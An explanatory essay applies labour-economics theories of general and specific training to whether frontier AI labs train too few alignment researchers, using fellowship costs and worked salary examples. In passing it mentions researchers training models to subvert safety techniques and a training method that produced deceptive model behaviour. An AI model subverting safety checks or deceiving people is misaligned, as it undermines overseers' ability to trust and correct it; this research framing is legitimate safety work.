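# Do AI labs train too few alignment researchers? Transferable skills, poaching and who pays

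## How alignment researchers are trained and why labs might train too few

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and avoid causing harm. Much of it takes place at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Universities, nonprofits and a few government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, do the rest. Alignment researchers learn many of their skills from more experienced colleagues, and those skills are useful to nearly every organisation in the field. Labour economists have studied occupations like this for decades, because employers may train fewer people if rivals can hire them and benefit from the training. The same reasoning underlies the worry that frontier labs train too few alignment researchers.

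### The work and the routes into it

According to the *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide for applicants, over 80% of full-time alignment researchers run experiments on AI models, and the rest do something closer to mathematics. Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes typical experimental work. Researchers train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques, to test whether the techniques still work. They also build tools that measure how well new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) work, and help write the papers.

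80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* separates contributors, who carry out projects, from research leads, who propose projects and manage the team. Contributors have to program well. Leads need research taste, the field's term for the ability to pick a promising direction, narrow a project to a manageable size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for the training nonprofit MATS in late 2025, concluded that taste is perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

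A doctorate is the slowest form of training, taking four to six years. The great majority of research leads have one, according to an 80,000 Hours guide, parts of which date from 2023. Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the alternatives are usually much worse at producing leads. But he thinks someone who wants to become a strong contributor does better to join a great team as an engineer.

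That advice is hard to follow because the teams want people who already know much of the work. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires engineers on the alignment team to have at least three years in software or machine learning. Anthropic looks for significant engineering experience and some experience of AI research. Most openings for beginners are internships and student placements. For example, Google places students on research teams for several months, and some of them work on safety, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). The MATS interviews suggest that employers prefer people who can work independently because senior staff have little time to supervise.

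Fellowships, which are fixed-term, paid research placements with a mentor and no promise of a job, fill some of the gap. Labs run some of them. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months each, and OpenAI (2026) announced a programme in April, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Nonprofits run many of the others. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) also lists the 13-week LASR Labs programme in London and the five-month Astra Fellowship in Berkeley.

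Many applicants start with less selective programmes. The *Roadmap* gives an acceptance rate of about 20% at SPAR, a part-time, unpaid online programme, and an estimated 3 to 10% at the full-time fellowships. Anthropic accepted 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, or at most 1.6%. The *Roadmap* estimates that the typical newcomer needs a year or more to move into alignment research.

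### What training costs, and what money can buy

Full-time routes generally provide a stipend or salary, computing power for experiments, a mentor's time, and access to AI models. Part-time programmes such as SPAR leave out the stipend. The cost is easiest to estimate for a lab fellowship. In early 2026 Anthropic offered its fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months that comes to roughly $65,000 for the stipend and $60,000 for computing.

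The cost of the mentor's time can only be estimated roughly. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and two or three hours is not unusual at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group that takes some of them. If reading drafts and answering messages bring the total to four hours, one fellow uses a tenth of the mentor's working week. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a later version of the advert, listed pay of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. At the midpoint, a tenth of four months' salary is about $14,000. Benefits and equity would add something, so a reasonable estimate is $15,000, which brings the whole placement to about $140,000.

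Other training routes split the costs differently. By Larkin's figures, MATS pays each participant $1,250 a week and allows $2,000 a week for computing, or $39,000 over twelve weeks before housing and staff. A five-year doctorate funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, costs $210,000 in stipend and research expenses, plus tuition.

Mentoring is the smallest of the three sums in the fellowship budget, at $15,000, yet employers describe mentors as scarce. According to the MATS interviews, even organisations with money to spend find that each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before quality drops. In a comment under *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team similarly forecast that management capacity would probably limit its growth. The $15,000 is misleadingly low because it counts only the mentor's salary for those hours.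 The research the mentor would otherwise have done may be worth several times as much to the lab where good mentors are rare.

MATS's findings call for some caution because it trains researchers, asks for donations in the same document, and drew impressions rather than counts from its interviews. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of writing on the subject and also found senior researchers in short supply, but much of that writing came from MATS.

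The number of trainees a mentor can take on is not fixed. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, has mentored around 60 fellows at MATS, where research managers meet most fellows weekly and take over some of the coordination. Donors can pay for research managers, stipends and computing, but they can't increase the total number of senior researchers this year. Higher pay moves existing researchers between projects, and new senior researchers appear only as today's trainees gain experience. Training too few people now therefore tends to limit how many can be trained later, because there will be fewer mentors.

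Anyone with a budget can experiment on open models, or on commercial ones through public interfaces, but outsiders generally lack access to unreleased models and knowledge of how a lab made them. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, a recruiting post for Google DeepMind's alignment team, write that such access lets the team do safety research that would be hard to do outside a frontier lab. The labs' own fellows mostly lack it too. Those at Anthropic work mainly with open models and public interfaces, and those at OpenAI have no access to internal systems. Teichman also reports for MATS that people can learn only at a lab how to build a safety measure into a commercial model without harming the model's other abilities.

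### The argument for undertraining

Undertraining means less training than there would be if everyone who gains from it shared the cost. Applied to frontier labs, the argument that it occurs runs as follows:

1. The skills are transferable: what a researcher learns at one lab is useful at the others.
2. Rival labs can hire the trained researcher.
3. Trainees cannot pay for the training, and cannot bind themselves to stay with the lab that gave it.
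4. The lab therefore recovers less than the training is worth, and trains too little.
5. The public loses as well as the labs, because safer AI benefits people who pay nothing for the research.

(Strictly, the fourth premise is a conclusion from the three before it.)

Suppose a lab spends $140,000 on a placement and then hires the fellow. Suppose also that the training raises the fellow's output by $100,000 a year for three years, at this lab or any other, a figure chosen for convenience. The training yields $300,000, so it is plainly worth doing. But rivals would also gain from the fellow's new skills, so the lab has to raise the fellow's pay to match their offers, say by $60,000 a year. That leaves the lab with $40,000 a year, or $120,000 over three years, which is less than it spent.

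If the researcher leaves after one year, the lab has recovered $40,000, and the new employer gains $80,000 over the next two years from training it did not pay for. Economists call that gain a poaching externality. The lab loses money even if the researcher stays, because outside offers have already pushed up the researcher's pay, so low turnover among trained researchers would not by itself refute the argument that labs train too few.

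The researcher is $180,000 better off in either case. If the researcher stayed all three years, a $25,000 contribution from them would have made the training profitable for the lab. If they left after one year, the lab would need $100,000 to break even, and the researcher could pay that and still be $80,000 better off. Premise 3 rules out such payments, and the argument fails without it. The loss is larger under premise 5, because the $300,000 counts only the work's value to employers.

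At first sight, the premise that alignment skills transfer between employers seems secure for fellowships, because fellows who use public tools and aim to publish their results are unlikely to be learning one company's secrets. It seems less secure for fitting safety measures into products, since the MATS interviews found that labs tend to give this work to engineers who already know the company's systems. As for the premise that rivals hire trained researchers, Farquhar and Shah report that many of the people their team has advised now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as at Google DeepMind, but they give no numbers.

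Premise 3 is too strong, because some trainees do pay for their training through lost earnings. A doctoral student on $40,000 a year might otherwise have had a software job in the San Francisco Bay Area, where median pay was already $222,000 in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. Participants in the part-time programmes work unpaid. The argument needs the weaker premise that trainees cannot pay enough.

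Labs do train people, including people they do not employ, which fits awkwardly with premise 4. MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar and Shah encourage team members who value outside research to advise on it, and describe this as a substantial investment in the capabilities of the whole field. Either labs recover more of the cost of training than the argument implies, or they have reasons to train people that do not depend on recovering it.

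### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that labs train too few researchers may mean that labs pay for little training, that too little training happens in total, or that the wrong party pays. One of these can be true without the others. If a donor pays the $140,000 and the researcher then joins a lab, the training has happened but the labs have paid nothing. The same is true if a doctoral student bears the cost in lost earnings, and one might think it right that the person who will earn the higher salary should pay.

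Whether labs pay for little training depends on what counts as training spending. At early-2026 rates, stipends and computing for 200 Anthropic fellows cost about $25 million, roughly the annual cost of 60 alignment researchers on mid-range salaries. That sum leaves out the hours senior staff spend on new colleagues, which may well account for most of any lab's training spending. Answering the question would require records of those hours.

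Whether too little training happens in total depends on how what an additional trained researcher would contribute compares with what the training would cost, and no budget can show that. Posts that stay vacant at high salaries would be evidence of a shortage, as would signs that rejected applicants would have done well if admitted. Low acceptance rates are poor evidence, because a programme may turn people away for lack of room or for lack of suitable applicants. Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that the problem is not simply a lack of places.

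Zurek also expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026, whereas 80,000 Hours estimated that only around 300 people worked on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022. The two figures measure different things, but they make it hard to believe that the field lacks training for beginners. Any undertraining is more likely to occur in the years when competent juniors learn to lead and teach. Much of that learning happens on the job at an employer's expense, so the argument about rivals is strongest there.

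Showing that the wrong party pays for training requires knowing who funds it, who gains from it and what would have happened otherwise. Donors support MATS, and some of its fellows go on to work at labs, but that alone does not make the arrangement a subsidy to the labs. It matters how much of the training would not have happened without the donors' money. If the labs would have trained the same people anyway, the donors have only saved them money. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of some 600 fellows, leaves open which fellowships send people to which labs, how many fellows stay in the field, and what difference the programmes made.

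## General training and who should pay for it

The fear that employers will not train people whom rivals can hire is much older than AI. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) cites the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1912 that employers had too little reason to invest in skills because trained workers could leave. Early writers concluded that governments should subsidise training at work.

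Gary Becker, whose theory still shapes how economists think about training, agreed that employers will not pay for training that is equally useful elsewhere. But he did not think this would leave people with too little training, because trainees benefit from it and can pay for it themselves.

### Becker's argument

General training raises a worker's output equally at many employers. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) gives the example of a doctor who trains at one hospital and can use the skills at others.

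Suppose many employers compete for the same worker. If one pays less than the worker's output is worth, another can offer slightly more and still make a profit, so the bidding stops only when pay equals the value of that output. Now suppose one employer gives the worker general training. The worker's output rises by the same amount at every employer, so rivals will raise their offers by that full amount. The employer that gave the training must match them or lose the worker, and either way it recovers none of the training's cost.

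Becker writes the employer's accounts as an equation:

MP + G = W + C

MP is what the trainee could produce by working normally during the training period, and W is the trainee's pay in that period. C is the full cost of the training, including teaching, equipment and the output lost while the trainee learns. G is the employer's later return, measured as the present value of the gap between the worker's output and pay in each following year. With general training that gap is zero every year, so G is zero and W = MP − C. This means the trainee's pay during training is lower than their normal output by the full cost of the training.

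An employer that gets none of the later return on training still has reason to provide it if trainees will pay at least what it costs. Becker (1964) makes this point in a footnote to *Investment in Human Capital*, a version of the article that became a chapter of his book. Trainees may prefer to buy training from an employer rather than a school if they learn better alongside the work, as seems to be the case for research taste.

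For example, suppose a lab spends a year teaching a junior alignment researcher to lead projects, at a cost of $250,000 in mentors' time, computing and the work the trainee would otherwise have done. The researcher's output is then worth $200,000 more a year for three years, at this lab or any other. The training yields $600,000, or $350,000 more than it costs. These sums are illustrative, and are larger than those for a four-month fellowship because the training is longer.

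With full competition, the researcher's pay rises by $200,000 a year, for a total gain of $600,000, and the lab gains nothing. Paying for the training would leave the lab $250,000 worse off whether the researcher stayed or left, but would leave the researcher $350,000 better off. Before tax, the researcher could borrow the $250,000 at 60% a year when the training ended, repay it from the raise, and come out slightly ahead.

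A rival that hires the researcher gains nothing either, since it pays $200,000 a year more for $200,000 a year of extra output, so there is no poaching externality here. A rival profits from someone else's training only if it can pay less than the training adds, as in the fellowship example, where the fellow's pay rose by less than their output.

Becker used this point against an analogy between training and invention. He thought skills differed from inventions because nobody can use a skill without the consent of the person who has it. That person can charge for its use, and so has a reason to pay for acquiring it. Without patents or secrecy, an inventor cannot stop competitors from using an invention, and may invest too little in making one.

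His example of an employer that ignored this logic was the US military of the 1950s. It covered much of the cost of teaching recruits to fly aircraft and repair machines, then paid them less than civilian employers would. It easily found recruits for skilled jobs but struggled to keep them. Those whose skills were more useful to civilians were less likely to re-enlist. Well over 90% of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

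Becker's model predicts that employers will not pay for general training, but it does not predict undertraining, which people who cite him on poaching often miss. The researcher in the example receives the whole $600,000 and bears the whole $250,000, and so has the right incentive to buy the training. More generally, trainees will keep buying training until another dollar spent on it adds only a dollar to their output, which is also the point where more training stops being worthwhile for society as a whole. Autor (2003) observes in a set of lecture notes, *Theories of the Provision and Payment of General Skills Training*, that high turnover in Becker's model has no effect on the incentive to train, whereas limits on what trainees can borrow have a large effect.

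According to *General Training by Firms, Apprentice Contracts, and Public Policy* (Malcomson, Maw and McCormick, 2000), people used Becker's analysis to justify dismantling the UK's system of trade apprenticeships. Acemoglu and Pischke note that if trainees' lack of money is the only obstacle, better loans may be a better remedy than subsidies. Someone who believes that labs train too few alignment researchers therefore has to show not only that rivals can hire them, but also that trainees cannot pay for their training or that the market differs from Becker's in some other way that matters.

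### Whether trainees can pay

The burden on trainees depends on what they could earn without the training. Under Becker's formula, a software engineer whose work is worth $250,000 a year would earn nothing during the year of training and $450,000 a year afterwards, which is within the range that Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers. A newcomer whose work is worth $150,000 would have to work for nothing and also pay the lab $100,000, and would then earn $350,000 a year. A researcher whose work at a lab is already worth $350,000 a year would receive $100,000 during the year of training.

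People in some other occupations do accept terms like these. Autor points out that families pay for much of college education, and that schools of law, medicine and business generally do not subsidise tuition. Acemoglu and Pischke mention securities brokers, many of them with business degrees, who work for close to the minimum wage until they earn their professional certificate.

The $250,000 cost is easier for the engineer to bear than it sounds, because most of it is forgone salary. The engineer needs only enough savings to live on for a year, which someone who spends $60,000 a year and saves $50,000 could build up in about 14 months. The newcomer would need $160,000 in cash to cover living costs and pay the lab. A doctoral student on a $40,000 stipend is unlikely to have saved that much.

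The newcomer could repay a loan from the later salary. At 10% interest, repaying $160,000 over three years would take about $64,000 a year, and even if tax took 40% of the $200,000 increase in pay, $120,000 would remain. But a lender has no good way to secure the loan. Becker notes that a borrower cannot offer skills as collateral, and that courts dislike contracts that come close to involuntary servitude. Governments lend to students, but a year of training inside a private company would not usually qualify.

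Becker himself was not sure that this problem was unique to training. He thought an eighteen-year-old who wanted to buy machinery for a new business would also struggle to borrow the full price at a moderate interest rate. But the young entrepreneur can wait a few years, build up a reputation and savings, and then borrow, whereas a trainee loses more by waiting.

The training may also fail. In the example, someone who pays $250,000 for a chance of gaining $600,000 needs at least a 42% chance of success to break even on average. Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full time and that many more went into safety work elsewhere. This gives some idea of the odds at an earlier stage, although many of those fellows might have found such jobs anyway. If the chance of success were 60%, the training would be well worth its cost on average, but two trainees in five would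 lose $250,000. Most individuals could not absorb that loss, although a lab that trained fifty people could absorb the losses on those who failed.

*Labor Turnover, Wage Structures, and Moral Hazard* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1985) makes a similar point about training that is useful at only one employer. Workers who pay for it and then dislike the job must either stay or lose what they paid for. General training reduces this risk because workers can take the skills to another job, but it does not protect someone who discovers after paying that they have little talent for research.

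Even a trainee with enough money and a willingness to take risks might refuse to pay, because much of the training is advice and practice, which are hard to specify in a contract. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that an employer could promise training, pay a low wage and then give the trainee routine work. In the model of Malcomson and colleagues, employers know their own training costs, but applicants do not. An employer whose costs are too high can take an applicant's money and provide no training. If there are enough such employers, applicants will pay nothing in advance, however much money they have. But if applicants know which employers will train them, they will pay up to the full value of what they expect to gain.

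There are few frontier labs, and applicants can find out a fair amount about their fellowships. For example, Anthropic names potential mentors and reports that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers. On-the-job training is harder for outsiders to judge, because they can't tell from a published paper whether a manager let a junior researcher choose the experiments or just assigned tasks.

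That difference matters because undertraining seems most likely in the years when competent juniors learn to lead. People at that stage already earn lab salaries, and many could live on $100,000 for a year without borrowing. Lack of money therefore better explains undertraining among newcomers, for whom training is comparatively plentiful, than among future research leads. For future leads, it probably matters more that a lab is hard to hold to a promise of mentoring.

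Becker's model does predict undertraining when trainees cannot pay. If the newcomer can contribute only $100,000 of the $250,000 cost, the lab would have to pay the other $150,000 and get none of it back. It declines, and training that would have produced a surplus of $350,000 does not happen. The trainee's lack of money gives the lab no reason to step in. Acemoglu and Pischke stress this because some economists had tried to explain employers' spending on general training by their workers' inability to borrow.

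Yet employers often do seem to pay. Barron, Berger and Black (1999), in *Do Workers Pay for On-The-Job Training?*, estimated that training lowers starting wages only slightly and raises productivity growth substantially, so they concluded that employers bear most of the cost. *Wages and Mobility* reports a much larger discount: workers still in training had starting salaries 18% lower than other workers. Such comparisons may miss a real pay cut, because employers may choose abler people for training, who would have earned more without it.

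Trainees at the labs seem to pay little of the cost of their training. Anthropic's fellowship stipend comes to about $200,000 a year, and *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports the same rate for the cohort starting in autumn 2026. This is far below a staff researcher's salary, but most fellows could not have had a staff job, and Anthropic also pays for their computing. Becker's theory allows for a company paying for such training if the fellows' work is worth more than it costs, or if part of what they learn is useful only at that company. Later theories add another reason, wage compression, in which training raises output by more than it raises pay.

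### Which alignment skills are general

Specific training raises a worker's output only at the employer that gives it. If the $200,000 a year in the example came entirely from specific training, rivals would offer the researcher no more than before, and the lab could in principle keep the whole $600,000. But a researcher who received none of the gain would have no financial reason to stay, and the lab would lose its investment if they left. Likewise, a researcher who had paid for the training would lose their investment if the lab dismissed them. Becker concluded that employers and workers would share the costs and the returns in the same proportion. With an equal split, the lab and the researcher would each put in $125,000 and receive $300,000.

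Most training teaches both general and specific skills. Suppose $150,000 of the yearly gain comes from skills that are useful anywhere, and the other $50,000 from skills that are useful only at this lab. Competition between employers raises the researcher's pay by the full value of the general skills, or $450,000 over three years. If the lab and the researcher split the value of the specific skills equally, the lab receives $75,000, so it will pay at most that much towards training that costs $250,000.

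Much of what alignment researchers learn is general by this definition. The clearest example is experiment design, which every lab doing alignment research needs, as do many employers outside the field.

Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of models, is narrower, and many technology companies have no use for it. But a skill can be general without being useful everywhere. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of operating a printing machine, which is of little use outside the printing industry but valuable to many firms within it. Interpretability methods are general in this sense as long as several organisations compete for people who know them. If only one lab did such work, the same training would be specific to that lab.

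Knowledge of one lab's internal tools looks like a standard case of specific knowledge. A researcher may know how to start an experiment on the company's computers, where the records are and whom to ask for help, but most of that is useless at another lab. Still, someone who has mastered one lab's system will probably learn the next one faster, so even this training is partly general.

Knowledge of unreleased models is the hardest to classify. Some of it concerns the quirks of a single model and loses its value when a new one replaces it. Some of it could be very valuable to a rival, such as which training method produced deceptive behaviour and which one removed it. That knowledge is not specific in Becker's sense, because it would raise the researcher's output elsewhere, but the duty of confidentiality limits its use. It resembles the inventions that Becker contrasted with skills, since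 the lab has a claim to it but not to the researcher's judgement. In practice, this knowledge is difficult to separate from judgement, because a researcher who may not describe a failed experiment from a former employer will still remember it and be slower to try it again.

### When each lab needs a different mix

It is hard to think of firm-specific skills that matter as much as general ones. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, complained that labour economists fall back on examples such as knowing where the restrooms are. He observed that academics know some useful things about their own university, but far less than they know about their subject. Yet in many studies, pay rises almost as much with years at one employer as with years of work in general, which is puzzling if so little of what people learn is specific to their employer.

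Lazear's solution was to treat every skill as general and let employers differ in the combination they need. He described a small Silicon Valley company that made software for reducing tax bills. Its managers had to know about tax, economics and Java programming. Many employers could use any one of these, but hardly any wanted all three in the same proportions. A manager who left would probably end up in a job that used only part of what they knew.

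The simplest version has two skills, A and B. An employer gives skill A a weight λ between 0 and 1 and skill B the remaining weight, so the worker's output is λA + (1 − λ)B. A worker who moves from an employer with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂ loses (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B). The loss is large when the two employers weight the skills very differently and the worker is much better at one skill than the other.

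Suppose the year of training adds $240,000 a year to the value of the researcher's interpretability skill and $80,000 to the value of their large-scale engineering skill, where each value is what an employer would gain if it used only that skill. The lab that gives the training puts three-quarters of the weight on interpretability and one-quarter on engineering, so its output rises by $200,000 a year, as before. Its only rival has the opposite weights and would gain $120,000. The lab can keep the researcher by raising their pay by $120,000, which leaves it $80,000 a year. Over three years it recovers $240,000, almost the full cost of training, even though both skills are general.

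A second rival that weights the skills equally would gain $160,000 a year from the researcher's training, so the original lab would have to raise its offer and would keep only $40,000 a year, or $120,000 in total. If another lab has exactly the same needs, the original lab keeps nothing, as in Becker's model. *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (Lazear, 2009), the published version of the theory, concludes that how employers and workers split the cost of training depends on the thickness of the market. A market is thick when workers can easily find many offers from employers that need similar skills.

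Some evidence suggests that the mix of skills matters. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson used measures of four basic skills to compare the jobs that displaced American workers lost with the ones they found next. Falls in pay were more closely associated with a change in the mix of skills than with a change of industry or occupation as such. The data cover 1984 to 2000 and the measures are broad, so they support the general idea better than they support any estimate for AI researchers.

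How much a frontier lab can recover in this way depends on how unusual its needs are. Lazear expected larger effects in new industries, which tend to combine skills in unfamiliar ways. He also simulated workers who had a 90% chance of staying with their employer. When the weights employers put on each of two skills varied evenly between 0 and 1, the gain in pay from staying was about 30% as large as the gain from general experience. It reached about 90% of that gain only when each employer used one skill and ignored the other. Frontier labs probably differ less than that, since they all build large language models and run similar experiments on them. But there are few of them, and a researcher with an uncommon speciality may find only one or two that would make full use of it.

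The mix of skills that workers learn also changes over a career. In Lazear's model, workers who expect to leave learn skills that suit the wider market, while those who expect to stay focus more on what their own employer needs, especially the longer they remain. A four-month fellow working on open models has good reason to learn skills that any lab would value. Someone three years into a job is more likely to be learning how to combine interpretability with that lab's training methods and products. The lab can therefore hope to recover more of its spending on established staff than on fellows, though a rival would still pay well for the established staff's research taste.

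## Why employers pay for transferable skills anyway

In Lazear's theory, a lab keeps part of the return on general training because no rival needs quite the same mix of skills. This is one case of a broader answer to Becker that Acemoglu and Pischke gave in two 1999 papers. *Beyond Becker* surveys the field, and *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* sets out formal models.

There is evidence that employers do pay for general training. Temporary-help agencies in the United States, for example, taught new staff typing and computer skills and paid the full monetary cost. One explanation is wage compression, which means that training raises a worker's pay by less than it raises their output, so the employer keeps the difference.

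### When general training pays the employer

Let τ be the amount of general training a worker receives, f(τ) the worker's output afterwards, w(τ) their pay and c(τ) the cost of the training. The employer's profit is f(τ) − w(τ) − c(τ). One more unit of training raises output by f′(τ) and pay by w′(τ), so the employer gets something back only if

f′(τ) > w′(τ)

Employers will pay for training only if it raises a worker's output by more than it raises their pay. They add training until the next unit would cost more than it adds to the gap between output and pay. In Becker's market, pay equals output at every level of skill, so employers gain nothing by paying for transferable skills.

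This condition is stricter than it looks, because an employer that pays people less than they produce may still have no reason to train them. Suppose changing jobs is enough trouble that a lab can pay every researcher $50,000 a year less than they produce. A researcher who produces $300,000 earns $250,000. A year of training costs the lab $250,000 and raises the researcher's output to $500,000 and their pay to $450,000. The lab makes $50,000 a year from this researcher both before and after the training, so it recovers none of the cost, even if nobody ever leaves.

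Now suppose that trained researchers lose more by leaving than untrained ones do, so the lab can pay a trained researcher $150,000 less than the value of their output. Pay then rises by only $100,000 a year, from $250,000 to $350,000. If nobody leaves, the lab gains $300,000 over three years and pays $250,000 for the training, so it comes out $50,000 ahead. The researcher also gains $300,000 over the three years.

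The researcher would be just as productive at a rival, so the skill is still general in the technical sense. But no rival offers to pay the skill's full value, so the current employer can keep part of the return, as it could with a specific skill. The margin is thin in this example. The lab breaks even on the training if the researcher's pay rises by about $117,000 a year, and loses money if it rises by more.

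Pay inside the lab depends on what the researcher could get outside it. Acemoglu and Pischke write v(τ) for the value of the worker's outside options and assume that the worker bargains for a share β of whatever they produce beyond that:

w(τ) = v(τ) + β[f(τ) − v(τ)]

If training raises a researcher's outside options by $50,000 a year and their output by $200,000, the researcher and the employer can bargain over the remaining $150,000. A researcher who gets a third of it receives a total raise of $100,000. Acemoglu and Pischke cite estimates of this share from 0.003 to 0.3, so a third is slightly above the highest.

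An employer that pays for training may still provide too little of it. In the example, the lab receives half of the gain. Suppose another six months of mentoring would cost $100,000 and add $50,000 a year to the researcher's output for three years. The extra mentoring would yield $150,000, but the lab would receive only $75,000 of that, so it would not provide the mentoring.

### When trainees can contribute too

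Acemoglu and Pischke also find that employers may bear the cost of training even when trainees can pay. If the employer and the trainee decide separately how much to contribute, whichever gains more from additional training pays the full cost.

The result changes if employers compete for trainees by offering packages of training and pay. A lab that expects to make $300,000 from a researcher after training them has to offer most of that in advance, or another lab will. In the example, competition would push pay during the training year to $50,000 above the value of the trainee's normal work, and the lab would also pay for the training.

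Wage compression therefore increases the total amount of training when trainees cannot help pay for it, because without compression nobody would pay. But if trainees can contribute, and employers compete and keep their promises, compression reduces training, because trainees who may later change employers cannot expect to receive the full value of their skills.

Future research leads at frontier labs probably fit the first description better, because it is hard to hold a lab to a promise of mentoring. Acemoglu and Pischke think broken promises of this kind are a better explanation than lack of money for why some trainees pay nothing toward their training.

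### Why pay can lag behind output

One reason is that finding another job takes time and the search may fail. In the simplest version of the model, a worker who quits has some chance of finding a new employer, and then bargains with that employer over pay. Suppose the chance is 90%, and workers get half of the value at stake in any bargain. Training that adds $200,000 a year to output then adds $90,000 to what the worker can expect to earn by leaving. Bargaining with the current employer brings the raise to $145,000. The employer keeps $55,000 a year, or $165,000 over three years, which is not enough to pay for the training in the example.

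Acemoglu and Pischke found some support for this in comparisons between countries. In the early 1990s, 48% of unemployed Americans left unemployment each month, compared with less than 8% of unemployed Germans. 72% of young German workers received formal training from their employers, compared with 10% of Americans in their first seven years at work. The training figures come from surveys with different methods, and the two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

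Pay scales can have the same effect. When a minimum wage or a union agreement sets a floor and workers find it hard to change jobs, an employer pays the floor or just enough to keep the worker, whichever is higher. If a worker's output is low enough, some training raises it without raising pay. Over some range, pay also stays flat as output rises where employers pay a premium to discourage slacking.

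Becker's theory implies that wage floors reduce training, because they stop trainees from accepting lower pay in return for it. Of four studies of American minimum wages that Acemoglu and Pischke cite, two found that minimum wages reduced training and two, including their own, found no effect. Acemoglu and Pischke suggest that employers may have paid for some of the training that workers no longer could, but a finding of no effect is weak support for that.

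A third cause, which matters more for research, is that some skills are worth more when combined with something the employer has and rivals lack, such as specialised equipment or colleagues with unusual knowledge. Suppose a year of training makes a researcher better at choosing experiments. This adds $200,000 a year to their output at a lab with plenty of computing power, but only $100,000 at an employer that can run half as many experiments. If that employer is the researcher's best alternative, the lab has to raise their pay by only $100,000 to keep them.

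The equipment encourages training only if it makes the training more valuable. If it added the same amount to every researcher's output, trained or not, the lab would earn more from all of them but would have no additional reason to train them. The equipment must also be hard for rivals to buy. Otherwise a new employer could buy it and pay the researcher their full value, and the original lab would get no return on the training.

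### Which causes apply to frontier labs

Minimum wages do not affect researchers on several hundred thousand dollars a year, but a lab's own salary bands might. Suppose training raised a researcher's output by $200,000 a year and moved them from the bottom to the top of Anthropic's advertised range, $350,000 to $500,000. Their salary would rise by $150,000, and the lab would keep the other $50,000 a year. Over three years that comes to $150,000, still less than the cost of the training. The range also leaves out shares, which a lab can use to reward people individually, and a salary band does little to protect the lab's gain once a rival bids above it.

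Job search is probably a weak cause too. Alignment researchers can usually look for another job while employed, so they run little risk of unemployment. Interviews and relocation are about as much of a nuisance for untrained researchers as for trained ones, so they resemble the fixed $50,000 in the earlier example, which gave the lab no reason to train.

Unvested shares, which employees lose if they leave before a set date, may keep researchers at a lab for years. But they don't make training more profitable if trained and untrained researchers would lose the same amount by leaving. A rival that offers to replace the lost shares also pays the same amount in either case. Shares would encourage labs to train researchers only if researchers stood to lose more by leaving as they became more skilled.

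The effect of attachment to a lab's mission depends on how much less pay researchers would accept to stay. If they would accept a fixed sum less, attachment works like the shares. If they would accept a certain percentage less, the discount grows with their outside offers, so the lab keeps part of the return on training. The discount could grow further for research leads, who have more influence over what the lab studies. But someone who cares about AI safety in general may be just as happy working on it at a rival or a nonprofit.

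The table applies these cases to the year of training that costs $250,000. It assumes that the lab pays just enough to keep the researcher and that nobody leaves.

| What makes leaving costly | Rise in yearly pay | Lab's gain over three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing; an equally equipped lab makes an offer | $200,000 | $0 |
| Unvested shares worth $50,000 a year, before and after training | $200,000 | $0 |
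| Researcher would take 20% less to stay for the mission | $160,000 | $120,000 |
| Training is worth half as much at the best alternative, which has less computing power | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Only the difference in computing power covers the cost of training. Attachment to the mission alone would cover it only if researchers accepted about 42% less than they could earn elsewhere.

Computing power and access to unreleased models are therefore the most promising explanations for why a lab would pay for this training. Farquhar and Shah's description of safety research that is hard to do outside a frontier lab suggests that both make research skills more valuable. But they give a lab an advantage mainly over universities, nonprofits and smaller companies, because other frontier labs have large amounts of computing power and unreleased models of their own. A researcher choosing between one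 frontier lab and a university may get a small raise after training, whereas one with offers from two frontier labs is likely to get most of what the training is worth.

### Bidding for known researchers

Acemoglu and Pischke considered whether rivals would bid away the employer's gains. In their job-search model, a rival that approaches a trained worker starts a bidding war, which ends when pay reaches the full value of the worker's output. The rival makes no profit at that wage, so if finding the worker costs anything, it has no reason to approach them.

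This argument is weaker in alignment research, because good people are easy to find. Researchers put their names on papers, and a handful of labs read the same papers. A rival may also value a particular researcher more than the current lab does, perhaps because it needs someone to lead a new team. It can then outbid the current lab and still profit, unless a contract prevents the move.

Whether the lab breaks even depends on how long the researcher's pay stays compressed. If the lab keeps $100,000 a year after training, it needs two and a half years to recover its $250,000. If the researcher publishes a well-regarded paper after the first year and rivals bid their pay up to its full value, the lab recovers only $100,000.

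Compression is therefore likely to be greatest for people whose work outsiders cannot easily judge, such as a contributor who is fifth author on a paper or who builds internal tools. Their lab may also know better than its rivals how able they are. Research leads are more visible, because contributors training to become leads get their own projects, and outsiders can see their new skills in the resulting papers. If so, labs have the least reason to pay for training contributors to become leads, which is the stage where undertraining already seemed most likely.

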